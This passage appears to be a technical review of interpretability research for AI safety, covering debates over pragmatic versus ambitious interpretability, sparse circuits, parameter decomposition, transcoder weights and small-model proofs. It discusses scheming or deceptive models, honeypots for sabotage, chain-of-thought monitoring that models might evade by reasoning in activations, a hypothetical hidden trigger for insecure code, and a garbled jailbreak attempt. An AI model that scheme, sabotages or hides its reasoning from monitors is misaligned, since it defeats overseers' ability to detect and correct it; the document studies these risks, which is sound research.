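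Researchers may also begin from curiosity, with no proxy task in mind, but the team recommends setting a time limit. Its own target is two weeks. When the time is up, the researchers look for a task that their findings help with, or at least a prediction that an experiment could prove wrong. If they find neither, they can extend the deadline once, but should then move on.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the evaluation-awareness work, is warier of proxy tasks. He finds them useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. One project he supervised began with the question of what the "assistant" character in a language model is, and went a month or two without a clear goal before the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. The two-week rule might have ended that project. Google DeepMind replies that,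 unlike most researchers, Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is almost always something to find.

### Objections to the pragmatic approach

The team anticipated the question "Aren't you just giving up?" and began its answer with "Maybe?" It concedes that, strictly speaking, it has given up on complete reverse engineering. But it says its real goal was always for advanced AI to go well, and it thinks the new approach is more promising and near-complete reverse engineering isn't necessary. Someone who believes that safety from a deceptive model requires a claim about all inputs would not accept this answer, because it assumes that something less is enough.

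A 2026 essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects to judging one kind of research by the standards of another. Interpretability research can be judged by whether researchers learned how a model works or by whether a safety metric improved. It argues that work on internals, which takes extra effort, will usually lose if it has to compete on the safety metric with methods that skip that effort. The surviving projects will be those that improved the metric, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. The essay favors committing either to understanding models or to improving safety metrics.

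The essay's main example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The method's developers acknowledge that the description can include things that aren't in the activations. The essay argues that such a tool provides no real understanding and could mislead anyone who relied on it for safety.

This criticism seems too strong when applied to audits. An auditor can treat a description as a lead and check it by other means, and researchers can measure how often such leads turn out to be right. The essay's broader objection is harder to dismiss. Google DeepMind argues that a proxy task can test understanding, for example by asking researchers to use their theory of a model to predict how it will respond to a changed prompt. But a good theory of one small part of a network may not predict anything practically important for years, and a team that reviews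 its projects every two weeks will tend to drop that kind of work.

The longest argument was in the comments under Google DeepMind's post. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote that choosing projects for their expected impact within ten years steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to. The examples are a little unfair, because we remember the curious people who turned out to be right. The team had already conceded that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team thinks the hard part is working out which ideas are worth persevering with.

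Ngo then criticised much of AI safety as "marginalist", meaning that people look for small reductions in risk and no longer try to solve the problem. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress happens this way, and that many people do believe such work can reduce the risk substantially. Ngo later said that the word "marginalist" was a mistake and that his harshest remarks hadn't been mainly about pragmatic interpretability, which he considered more principled than his other examples.

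Shah and Ngo still disagreed about whether researchers need to know in advance that their methods will work. Shah thinks that monitoring chains of thought and similar measures could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not be able to tell beforehand that they would. Ngo wants more scientific work, and for him one mark of such work is that if it succeeds, people will know in advance. He thinks the alternative relies on luck and can also do harm. Shah agrees that any particular project might backfire but expects the work as a whole to reduce the risk substantially.

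Their views on how AI will develop explain part of this. In another interview with Wiblin, recorded the same week as the exchange, Shah said he considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, and he expects researchers to see problems coming and have time to work on them. If he is right, developers will often be able to learn from a flaw they missed. But they will need the kind of advance knowledge that Ngo is asking for if they cannot recover from the first serious failure.

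### The team's position in July 2026

The team has kept to its new course. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes interpretability work that includes probes that help detect misuse of Gemini in production, and "model forensics", which investigates suspicious behaviour, as in the shutdown case, to find out whether bad intent caused it. The team hasn't entirely abandoned its older tools, and has released sparse autoencoders and transcoders for other researchers to use on its open model Gemma 3.

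Much of the team's safety work depends on being able to read a model's chain of thought. Shah and Farquhar argue that a model has to use its chain of thought for difficult reasoning, so a model planning something complicated would probably reveal the plan there. Future models might do more of their reasoning in activations that nobody can read directly, which would remove the simple method that worked so well in the shutdown case. Preparing for this is now a key goal of the interpretability team.

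Shah and Farquhar also acknowledge the limits of auditing. They call automated audits very tractable but say it is unclear whether they matter for preventing an existential catastrophe. They think an evaluation that still worked on a deceptive model would be hugely important, but very intractable. They have built realistic honeypots to see whether models will attempt sabotage. They guess that these are unlikely to catch a very competent schemer, though they might catch an early, clumsier one.

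## The case for full understanding without a guarantee

Researchers can try to explain whole networks without seeking proof. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI responds to the pragmatic turn by arguing that the field should keep trying to understand neural networks fully and should measure its progress by how faithful its explanations are. He gives this as his personal opinion, not on behalf of OpenAI's interpretability team. He concedes that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks few other results would be as valuable.

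Gao first argues that understanding a model can let us distinguish hypotheses that we can't distinguish from its behaviour, such as whether a well-behaved model is honest or scheming. He compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each run provides a few bits of information, but the overall picture stays confusing. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger often immediately discovers several wrong assumptions she had been making.

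Gao also expects understanding to carry over to unfamiliar systems. Future AI will probably be very different from current models, and a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of seeing which changes will break it. He contrasts this developer with someone who fixes software by toggling settings until it runs and has no idea when it will stop working again.

Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability, describes a real case in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering. OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was off, but they had no good way to trace that impression to a change in the model. Goodfire thinks interpretability tools might have helped, though nobody has shown that the tools available at the time were good enough.

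### Scoring an explanation

Nanda's complaint that researchers have no ground truth for their explanations applies to this programme too. Gao answers that researchers can test an explanation by making the network rely on it. He proposes two kinds of measure.

To test an explanation of a feature, researchers use it to predict how strongly the feature will activate at each point in a text. They then replace the real activations with the predicted ones and let the model continue. If its performance drops, the explanation has left out something the model was using.

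Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient and necessary for some behaviour. It is sufficient if the model still behaves the same way when they disable everything else, and necessary if disabling the circuit alone ruins the behaviour. A common way to disable a part is *mean ablation*, which fixes its activation at its average value. *Causal scrubbing* is stricter. The behaviour has to survive when researchers replace the activations of any part that is irrelevant according to the explanation with values recorded on other inputs, and when they swap any two values that mean the same thing according to the explanation.

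Gao admits that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics so far. Researchers therefore use weaker metrics and try to move to stronger ones over time. He considers this a healthy feedback loop because, with so much room to improve, researchers can tell whether they are making progress. But they have little incentive to publish a circuit that passes a stricter test if it looks no more impressive than the last one, and he wants the field to reward rigour more.

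A score of zero is more of a problem for a developer who wants to use these explanations in a safety case now. Even a perfect score would not prove a claim about all inputs, because researchers calculate it on only a sample.

### Models with most of their connections removed

Gao's main evidence of progress is his own team's paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The team trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has few connections, so the model has less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

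The team then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task after mean ablation disabled the rest of the model. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance, so by these tests the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

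One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model computes one signal that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small parts) and 9 connections.

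Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and uses the result as the depth of nesting. An average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to get the depth wrong in a long nested list. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for Gao's claim about debugging, because the researchers found a weakness in dense models by understanding a mechanism in a sparse one.

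In his essay, Gao compares these circuits with a well-known one from 2022, which included more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the feed-forward blocks. His team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison is awkward, because his team built new models that are easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers explained an existing model.

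Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, each in about a day, and chose them because they looked simple. The explanations also cover only what the parts do on one task, and the parts may do other things. For example, the four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9. They say that their circuits do not fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing. Some tasks met the requirement that equivalent values be interchangeable, but many did not.

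Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because AI chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Better engineering could narrow the gap, but the team thinks that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones. The team has also had trouble getting past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Developers are therefore unlikely to build their best models this way.

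The team's alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In one early experiment, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on a different task, had a weaker effect. The team suggests that a bridged model covering a narrow area, such as deception or goal-seeking, could be useful for safety cases. But it would have to cover the right area, and an auditor would miss anything the bridges failed to translate.

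### Tidy explanations that are wrong

Passing the ablation tests doesn't guarantee that a circuit is what the model uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and reproduced the main result, though the advantage over dense models was smaller on one of his three tasks. He then had the search algorithm look for a circuit that did a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence about a girl with "when" and a sentence about a boy with "is". It found one with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", took around 10 nodes.

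Drori also looked at sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can predict the pronoun correctly by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The two rules agree whenever the names have different genders, as they did in all the examples the algorithm saw. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been using the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that used only the second rule and failed on nearly all the same-gender sentences.

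Drori concludes that the search algorithm is flawed but leaves open whether sparse training is promising. He disabled parts by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation but perhaps less faithful ones. Even so, his results are a warning against judging explanations by how small they are and how well they perform a task.

A researcher who works on a related method explained in the comments how this can happen. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Disabling both changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, but disabling either one alone changes the output by 5. An algorithm that can choose among thousands of parts will find many such cancellations. The proposed remedy is to have an adversary search for the combination of supposedly irrelevant parts that does the most damage when disabled.

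### Taking apart an ordinary model's weights

That related method is *parameter decomposition*, which splits a trained network's weights into simpler pieces and so doesn't require a new model. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced it on toy models. Their version used a lot of memory because each piece was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix separately:

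W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a matrix built from two vectors, u and v. It reads one direction in the incoming activations, v, and writes to one direction in the output, u. There can be more terms than the original matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to be needed as rarely as possible. Removing the pieces a given input doesn't need, in any combination, wholly or partly, should also leave the output unchanged. Even if each piece is either kept or removed entirely, 100 unneeded pieces give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check. The 2025 method tried random combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversary to search for combinations that change the output.

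They applied this version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They report that it needed fewer active pieces than transcoders to reach the same accuracy, that the pieces were about as easy to interpret, and that it was less prone to splitting one concept into several. It also worked on attention layers, where a single computation often involves several heads. As a demonstration, they used their understanding of the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

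This comes closer to supporting a claim about the whole network than a circuit for one task does, because the pieces have to account for all the weights. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay wondered whether researchers could explain a model on every small region of its inputs and still have no explanation that holds for all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that pieces which survive adversarial removal should allow explanations of individual inputs to be combined into a more global one. But their adversary attacks the decomposition on text the researchers supply, and doesn't search for unusual inputs. Its search is also imperfect, so it could miss a harmful combination.

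### How much of a network has an explanation

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many of a model's individual weights people can describe without first choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed in a large body of text. They then used a language model to propose short rules for when each weight matters, such as near verbs of speech like "shouted".

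To score a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule applied. Let L₀ be the intact model's prediction error, L₁ the error with the weight removed everywhere, and L₂ the error with the weight restored where the rule applies. Then

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀).

If removing the weight raises the error by 10 units and the partly restored model is still 2 units worse than the original, recovery is 80%. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 75% and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply recovered no more than 25%. The rule also could not apply to more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would reach 100% recovery without explaining anything.

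The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strict test required a rule to hold reliably across ten new text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
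| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable short description, even in models built to be interpretable. Many of those weights hardly affect the output, but only about a quarter of the influential weights have such a description. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't fully explain what the weight does. A single weight is probably the wrong unit for dense models, so results there might improve with a better choice of parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary feed-forward neurons give circuits as sparse as autoencoder features do.

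### Whether "ambitious" still means anything

A commenter on Gao's essay thinks full understanding is unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about a model, because models absorb too much of the world's detail for anyone to hold in their head. A person might instead look up the relevant details for each question. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires all the detail.

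Gao could settle for heuristic arguments, which fall short of proof but are much more robust than anything pragmatic methods offer. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this approach. But networks compensate when researchers disable a part, and some attention heads suppress the answer that the rest of the network promotes, so even heuristic explanations are hard to get right. The commenter also asks why work that aims only for heuristic arguments should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the commenter likes most of the ambitious projects and wants them to continue.

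The objection about hidden structure seems correct, and it means Gao's programme can't, as it stands, support claims about all inputs. Gao doesn't promise to support such claims, so the objection weakens his own position less. The two camps also still differ in practice. Gao would count a more faithful explanation as progress even if it helped with no current safety task, whereas Google DeepMind's team would want to see it help with one.

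Another commenter defends the ambitious approach by arguing that acting on a warning signal can make it less reliable. If developers keep changing a model until the signal disappears, they may have removed the problem or only the signal's ability to detect it. The harder they optimise against the signal, the weaker its absence is as evidence that the problem is gone, and an audit's measured success rate p becomes out of date. The commenter thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can become. With real understanding, developers could find and correct the cause of a problem, and their explanations might also make them harder to fool.

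That last advantage is still a conjecture. An incomplete explanation of a network has the same weakness as any other signal, because a problem could move into the part it leaves out. The adversaries in parameter decomposition test whether an explanation fits a fixed model. None of the experiments above tested whether explanations stay faithful when developers optimise the model against them.

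## Whether circuit weights that do not depend on the input can support claims about every input

Ruling out harmful circuits without running the model, as Olah hopes to do, requires a measure of the connections between features that doesn't depend on a sample of text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, derived such a measure from weights alone. It gives one number for each pair of features, which is the same for every prompt.

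### A connection that is the same for every input

Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether it sometimes stays inactive when a Polish surname appears. A sparse autoencoder can't answer these questions because the feed-forward block between the two features is nonlinear, so the effect of the Polish surname feature depends on the rest of the input. She can measure the effect on one input at a time or average it over many, but the average describes only the inputs in her dataset.

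A transcoder replaces the block with something simpler. Each of its features has an *encoder vector* e, which determines when the feature activates, and a *decoder vector* d, the direction that the feature adds to the block's output. If x is the input to the block, the feature's activation is

z = max(0, e · x + b),

where b is a constant and e · x is a dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results). The block's output is then approximately the sum of z times d over all the features, plus another constant.

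The derivation also uses the *residual stream*, a running total that a language model keeps at each position in the text. Each layer adds its output to the total, and later layers take the total as their input. An earlier feature therefore adds z times d to the total. If a later feature has the encoder vector e′, the earlier feature changes its input by

z × (d · e′).

The activation z varies with the prompt, but d · e′, the *input-invariant weight*, is fixed after transcoder training. If this weight is 0.4 and the earlier feature activates at strength 5, that feature adds 2 to the later feature's input, whatever the rest of the prompt contains.

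The same calculation works for the tokens in a model's vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, the tokens with the largest direct effect were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these tokens, Dunefsky and colleagues could guess that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames, without looking at any text that activates it.

The researchers also tested the method with blind case studies. They chose features at random and tried to work out what each one did without reading the text that activated it. For one feature, they traced connections back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it activates on semicolons inside academic citations, then confirmed this by checking the text. The studies did use activations recorded on the hidden text, so the answer did not come from the weights alone.

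### What the fixed weight leaves out

The derivation relies on several simplifications that matter little for describing typical text but a lot for a claim about every input. Even with a perfect transcoder, one weight doesn't determine whether the later feature activates, because that depends on the combined contributions of all the earlier features, whose activations depend on the input. Models also rescale the residual stream before each block by an amount that depends on its size, so the effective connection varies somewhat between inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues replace this rescaling with a constant that they estimate from data.

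They also take attention as given. Fixed weights determine what an attention head copies from other positions in the text, but the input determines how much it copies from each. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* describes a similar method, whose graph is exactly linear for the feed-forward blocks and for what attention heads copy, but not for where the heads attend.

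Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built on this work in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained transcoders whose features can add to the output of every later layer, and used them to trace how a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku produce particular answers. Given a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". It attends to the earlier "Sally" because that word also followed "Aunt". Their method traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but can't explain why the model attended to it. They found many cases where this gap made their graphs essentially useless. If a harmful behaviour depended mainly on where a model attends, the fixed weights between features would not reveal it either.

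Transcoders also have reconstruction error, which averaged about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku in the largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained. When they ran the small model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward blocks, it chose the same next token as the original about half the time, on a test set that excluded the easiest predictions. These figures are averages over ordinary text and do not bound the error on other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function and be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

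An attacker would try unfamiliar inputs. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked for password-stealing malware in a message with garbled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. The researchers tried to trace the refusal back to the request, but they could get no further than the garbled words, where almost everything they found was reconstruction error.

### Connections that the model has no use for

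Some of the fixed weights are large but correspond to nothing useful in the model. Because of superposition, the features' directions overlap slightly in the residual stream, so nearly every feature has some connection to nearly every later one, useful or not. Researchers call the weights of the useless connections *interference weights*.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clear example from a one-layer model. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting that "E" follows "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Training did not remove it because other parts of the model usually override it.

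Larger models seem to have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games led to unrelated features. They also found that a significant proportion of extremely large positive weights, those beyond the top one in a million, joined features that never activated together in about 150 million tokens of text. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive, because a larger sample might include text that uses those connections.

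Researchers can't simply discard the small weights and keep the large ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained toy networks in which they knew the true connections. They describe the results in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note that they ask readers to treat with low confidence. In a simple version, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, they trained two networks from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the real and interference weights overlapped in size.

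Even correct weights can be misleading. Turner and colleagues describe a feature that activates strongly only on line breaks, mostly in computer code. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, which suggested that it activated at particular positions, but a second route through attention almost cancelled them. The most important weights were negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, which kept the feature from activating on tokens other than line breaks.

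### Filtering by how often features activate together

Ameisen and colleagues deal with interference by asking how much the model uses each connection. Let V be the fixed weight between an earlier feature with activation a and a later feature with activation a′. Their adjusted weight is

V × E[a a′] / E[a′],

where E means an average over a dataset. The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, giving more weight to the tokens on which the later feature is strongly active. If the two features never activate together, the adjusted weight is zero, however large V is. They call this measure *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA.

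With the game feature's connections ranked this way, many more of them made sense. Many unrelated ones dropped out, while a connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee remained. This helps show what a model does on ordinary text, but the result again depends on a distribution, because E[a a′] comes from a sample.

Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever the prompt mentions a certain year. It has a feature for the year, a feature for insecure code, and a large weight between them. Both features might be common in the dataset, but if no document combines them, the adjusted weight is zero. The analysis would then discard the connection that causes this behavior, and the model would still write insecure code when a user mentioned the year.

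The adjustment can also miss inhibition. A strongly negative weight can stop the later feature from activating whenever the earlier one does, so the two never activate together and the connection disappears from the results. Such connections can matter for safety. Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit in which features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer, and their method would have trouble finding a similar circuit that suppressed refusals. TWERA can also promote connections with extremely small fixed weights if the features often activate together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites this departure from the original weights, and the dependence on a dataset, as reasons TWERA is less reliable as a fully weight-based method.

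Turner and colleagues tried two better measures. The first estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, and they calculated it for every weight over about 537 million tokens. The second takes more compute and measures whether removing the weight makes the predictions better or worse. By both measures, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is interference. But both are averages over data, so a connection that matters only when a rare trigger appears could score near zero, just like a connection that does nothing.

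Filtering also leaves many weights to interpret. The one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters, which become about 331 million weights when researchers write out a separate one for each pair of features, tokens or positions. Turner and colleagues could remove the 70% with the least effect and increase the model's prediction error by only about 0.01, from a total of roughly 3.3. Removing 85% increased it by a little under 0.1 and would leave around 50 million weights. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped the model on average, though many helped very little. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a whole model's circuits, and suspect that researchers will need a better set of features.

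Another approach is to prevent the extra connections from forming. The sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained have few weights. Turner and colleagues also mention transcoders trained with most of the connections between their features switched off, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Such a substitute is easier to read, but the original model keeps its interference. If that interference affects the model's output on some input, a substitute without it will get that input wrong, and the effect will be part of the reconstruction error.

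### Whether safety researchers can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that researchers can ignore interference weights when they study alignment, or at least that these weights matter much less than real ones. They aren't fully convinced, and write that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They also suggest that the ability to analyse a whole model's circuits may depend on whether the claim is true.

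There is a reasonable case for ignoring weights that come from accidental overlaps between directions. A model that deceived its developers over a long period would need mechanisms for planning and for tracking what the developers know. Training would have to build those mechanisms for some use, since accidental overlaps are unlikely to produce them. Someone who wants to rule out only "deliberate" failures, as Olah allowed in his earlier note, might therefore need to examine only the real weights.

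A claim that covers jailbreaks can't include this exception. Interference weights affect the model whenever the features they connect are active, and an attacker can search for inputs that activate the right features. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

Even for deliberate failures, researchers would first have to separate the two kinds of weight. The definitions that Olah and colleagues propose rely on the network's performance on data, and applying them to every weight in a large model would take too much computation. Any measure based on data could also misclassify a circuit with a rare trigger as interference, as in the insecure-code example.

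### An illustration of typical and worst cases

An example with invented numbers shows how far typical behaviour can be from the worst case. Suppose a feature linked to harmful behaviour activates when its total input exceeds 2. It has interference weights from 10,000 earlier features, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, and no earlier feature can activate above 5. Each earlier feature can therefore change that total by at most 0.05.

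On a typical token, 50 of the earlier features are active. Assume that they are a random selection, and that all of them are at full strength. Most of their effects cancel, and the total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

0.05 × √50 ≈ 0.35.

The threshold of 2 is more than five standard deviations from the mean. Exceeding it would require at least 46 of the 50 active features to have positive weights, which would happen on about one token in five billion.

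In the worst case, all the active features have positive weights. If at most 50 can be active, the total is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, which is above the threshold. If there is no limit, all 5,000 features with positive weights could be active at once, for a total of 250. The harmful feature almost never activates, but a researcher with only these weights can't prove that it never will.

A limit of 40 active features would be enough for a proof, since 40 × 0.05 is 2. The largest transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* averaged 88 active features per token for the small model and 235 for Haiku, and these averages do not rule out much higher numbers on unusual text. Developers could build a transcoder that never keeps more than 40 features active, but the limit would apply only to this substitute, which might then reproduce the original less accurately.

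The worst case may also be impossible. Perhaps no text activates 50 features with positive weights at once, because some of them represent things that can't occur together. To rely on this, the researcher would have to prove which combinations the earlier layers can produce on any input. Those layers have interference too, so she would face the same problem there.

The estimate of one in five billion is also fragile, because it assumes independent signs. Suppose the active features come in ten groups of five, and each group shares a sign. The standard deviation rises to about 0.79, and the total exceeds 2 whenever all ten groups are positive, which happens about once in 1,000 tokens. Signs may also be correlated in practice. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reports that in sparse autoencoders with more freedom in their design, pairs of features that activate together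 shift towards decoder directions that reinforce each other. That result concerns overlaps within one dictionary and may not carry over to weights between layers, but it is a reason to test whether the signs are independent.

If the independent estimate were right, it would support a strong distributional claim, although the feature would still activate about 200 times a day in a service that processed a trillion tokens a day. The claim would not cover an attacker who searches for text that simultaneously activates the features with positive weights.

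### What researchers can do with the weights

Researchers can use the same weights to look for such text before an attacker does. Starting from a feature they consider dangerous, they can list the earlier features and tokens with the largest positive effects on it, write prompts that combine them, and run those prompts on the original model. If a prompt produces harmful behaviour, they have found a flaw, even though the transcoder was inaccurate and the weights came with no guarantee. If none does, they know only that this search failed. In an audit, the method could still raise the chance of finding a trigger that ordinary test prompts would miss.

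The weights are also a good source of hypotheses about what a feature responds to. Ameisen and colleagues found that the features feeding into a general "harmful requests" feature included many for specific kinds of harm. An auditor could check whether any kind she cared about was missing, then test the model on requests of that kind. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the second year has to be later than the first. The strongest fixed connections to the relevant features led back to two-digit numbers, which make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The explanation was partial, because the transcoder did not recover all of the model's performance on the task.

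Fixed weights have worked especially well for addition. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" fed into features for answers ending in 5. Restricting the problem removed most of the interference. But a developer could also check a claim about every one of these sums by running the model on all 10,000.

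Some claims about the substitute model do hold for every input they cover. Within a single step of the substitute, with attention and rescaling held fixed, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers being added. Write f(p, q) for the later feature's input when the numbers are p and q. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

Suppose a feature activates when its input is positive, and that input is the sum of a separate contribution from each number. If the feature activates for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two cases add up to a positive total. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four contributions, so they have the same total, and at least one of them must be positive. The feature must then also activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No such feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate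 numbers. The substitute needs an intermediate step, and Ameisen and colleagues found features that provide it.

This proves that something is absent without using a dataset, but the proof requires holding a lot fixed. To extend the result to the original model, a researcher would have to account for every possible attention pattern and bound the reconstruction error on every input. Averaging the error over a sample doesn't provide that bound.

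## What has been proved or estimated about small models

When a network is small enough, researchers can prove things about it directly, without using a substitute model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward block. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million), so the researchers could run them all and compare what they had proved with the models' actual performance. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

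Each model's attention head gives a number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, so it attends mostly to the largest number in the sequence, and it copies what it attends to into the output. The rest of the model, including the parts that register each number's position, contributes very little.

### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues proved theorems of the form

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every model M of this type.

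C is a procedure that calculates a number from a model's weights. The researchers proved that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, then ran C on each of their models. If C returns 0.95, the model answers at least 95% of inputs correctly. This guarantee holds even if the researchers have misunderstood how the model works, but a misunderstanding would make the number low.

They used their interpretation to decide which parts of the model the proof could handle with little computation. For the unexplained parts, they used *pessimal ablation*, which sets those parts to whichever possible values most harm the model's performance. Mean ablation, which sets them to their average values, wouldn't work because a proof has to allow for every value they might take. Suppose the explained part of a model favours the right answer over its nearest rival by 5 points. If the rest can shift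 that margin by at most 3 points, the model must be right. If the rest could shift it by 6, the proof has to count the input as an error, even if the actual shift is only 0.1.

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. These three show the trade-off, with accuracies averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
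| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. The number of operations in the cubic proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. For the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, it checks sequences made from the 50, the final 30, and copies of either the 10 or the 20. Roughly speaking, if a model of this type gets all of those right, it must get the original right too. This proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

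The sub-cubic proof cuts computation by another factor of 16, but lowers the bound by 25 percentage points. It groups together numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them. It also considers some parts of the model separately, which loosens the bound because the proof must allow for combinations of worst cases that no input can produce. For example, one part's worst case might be a last number of 3, and another's a last number of 60. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by rearranging the sums. Without that change, the bound was only 34.9%.

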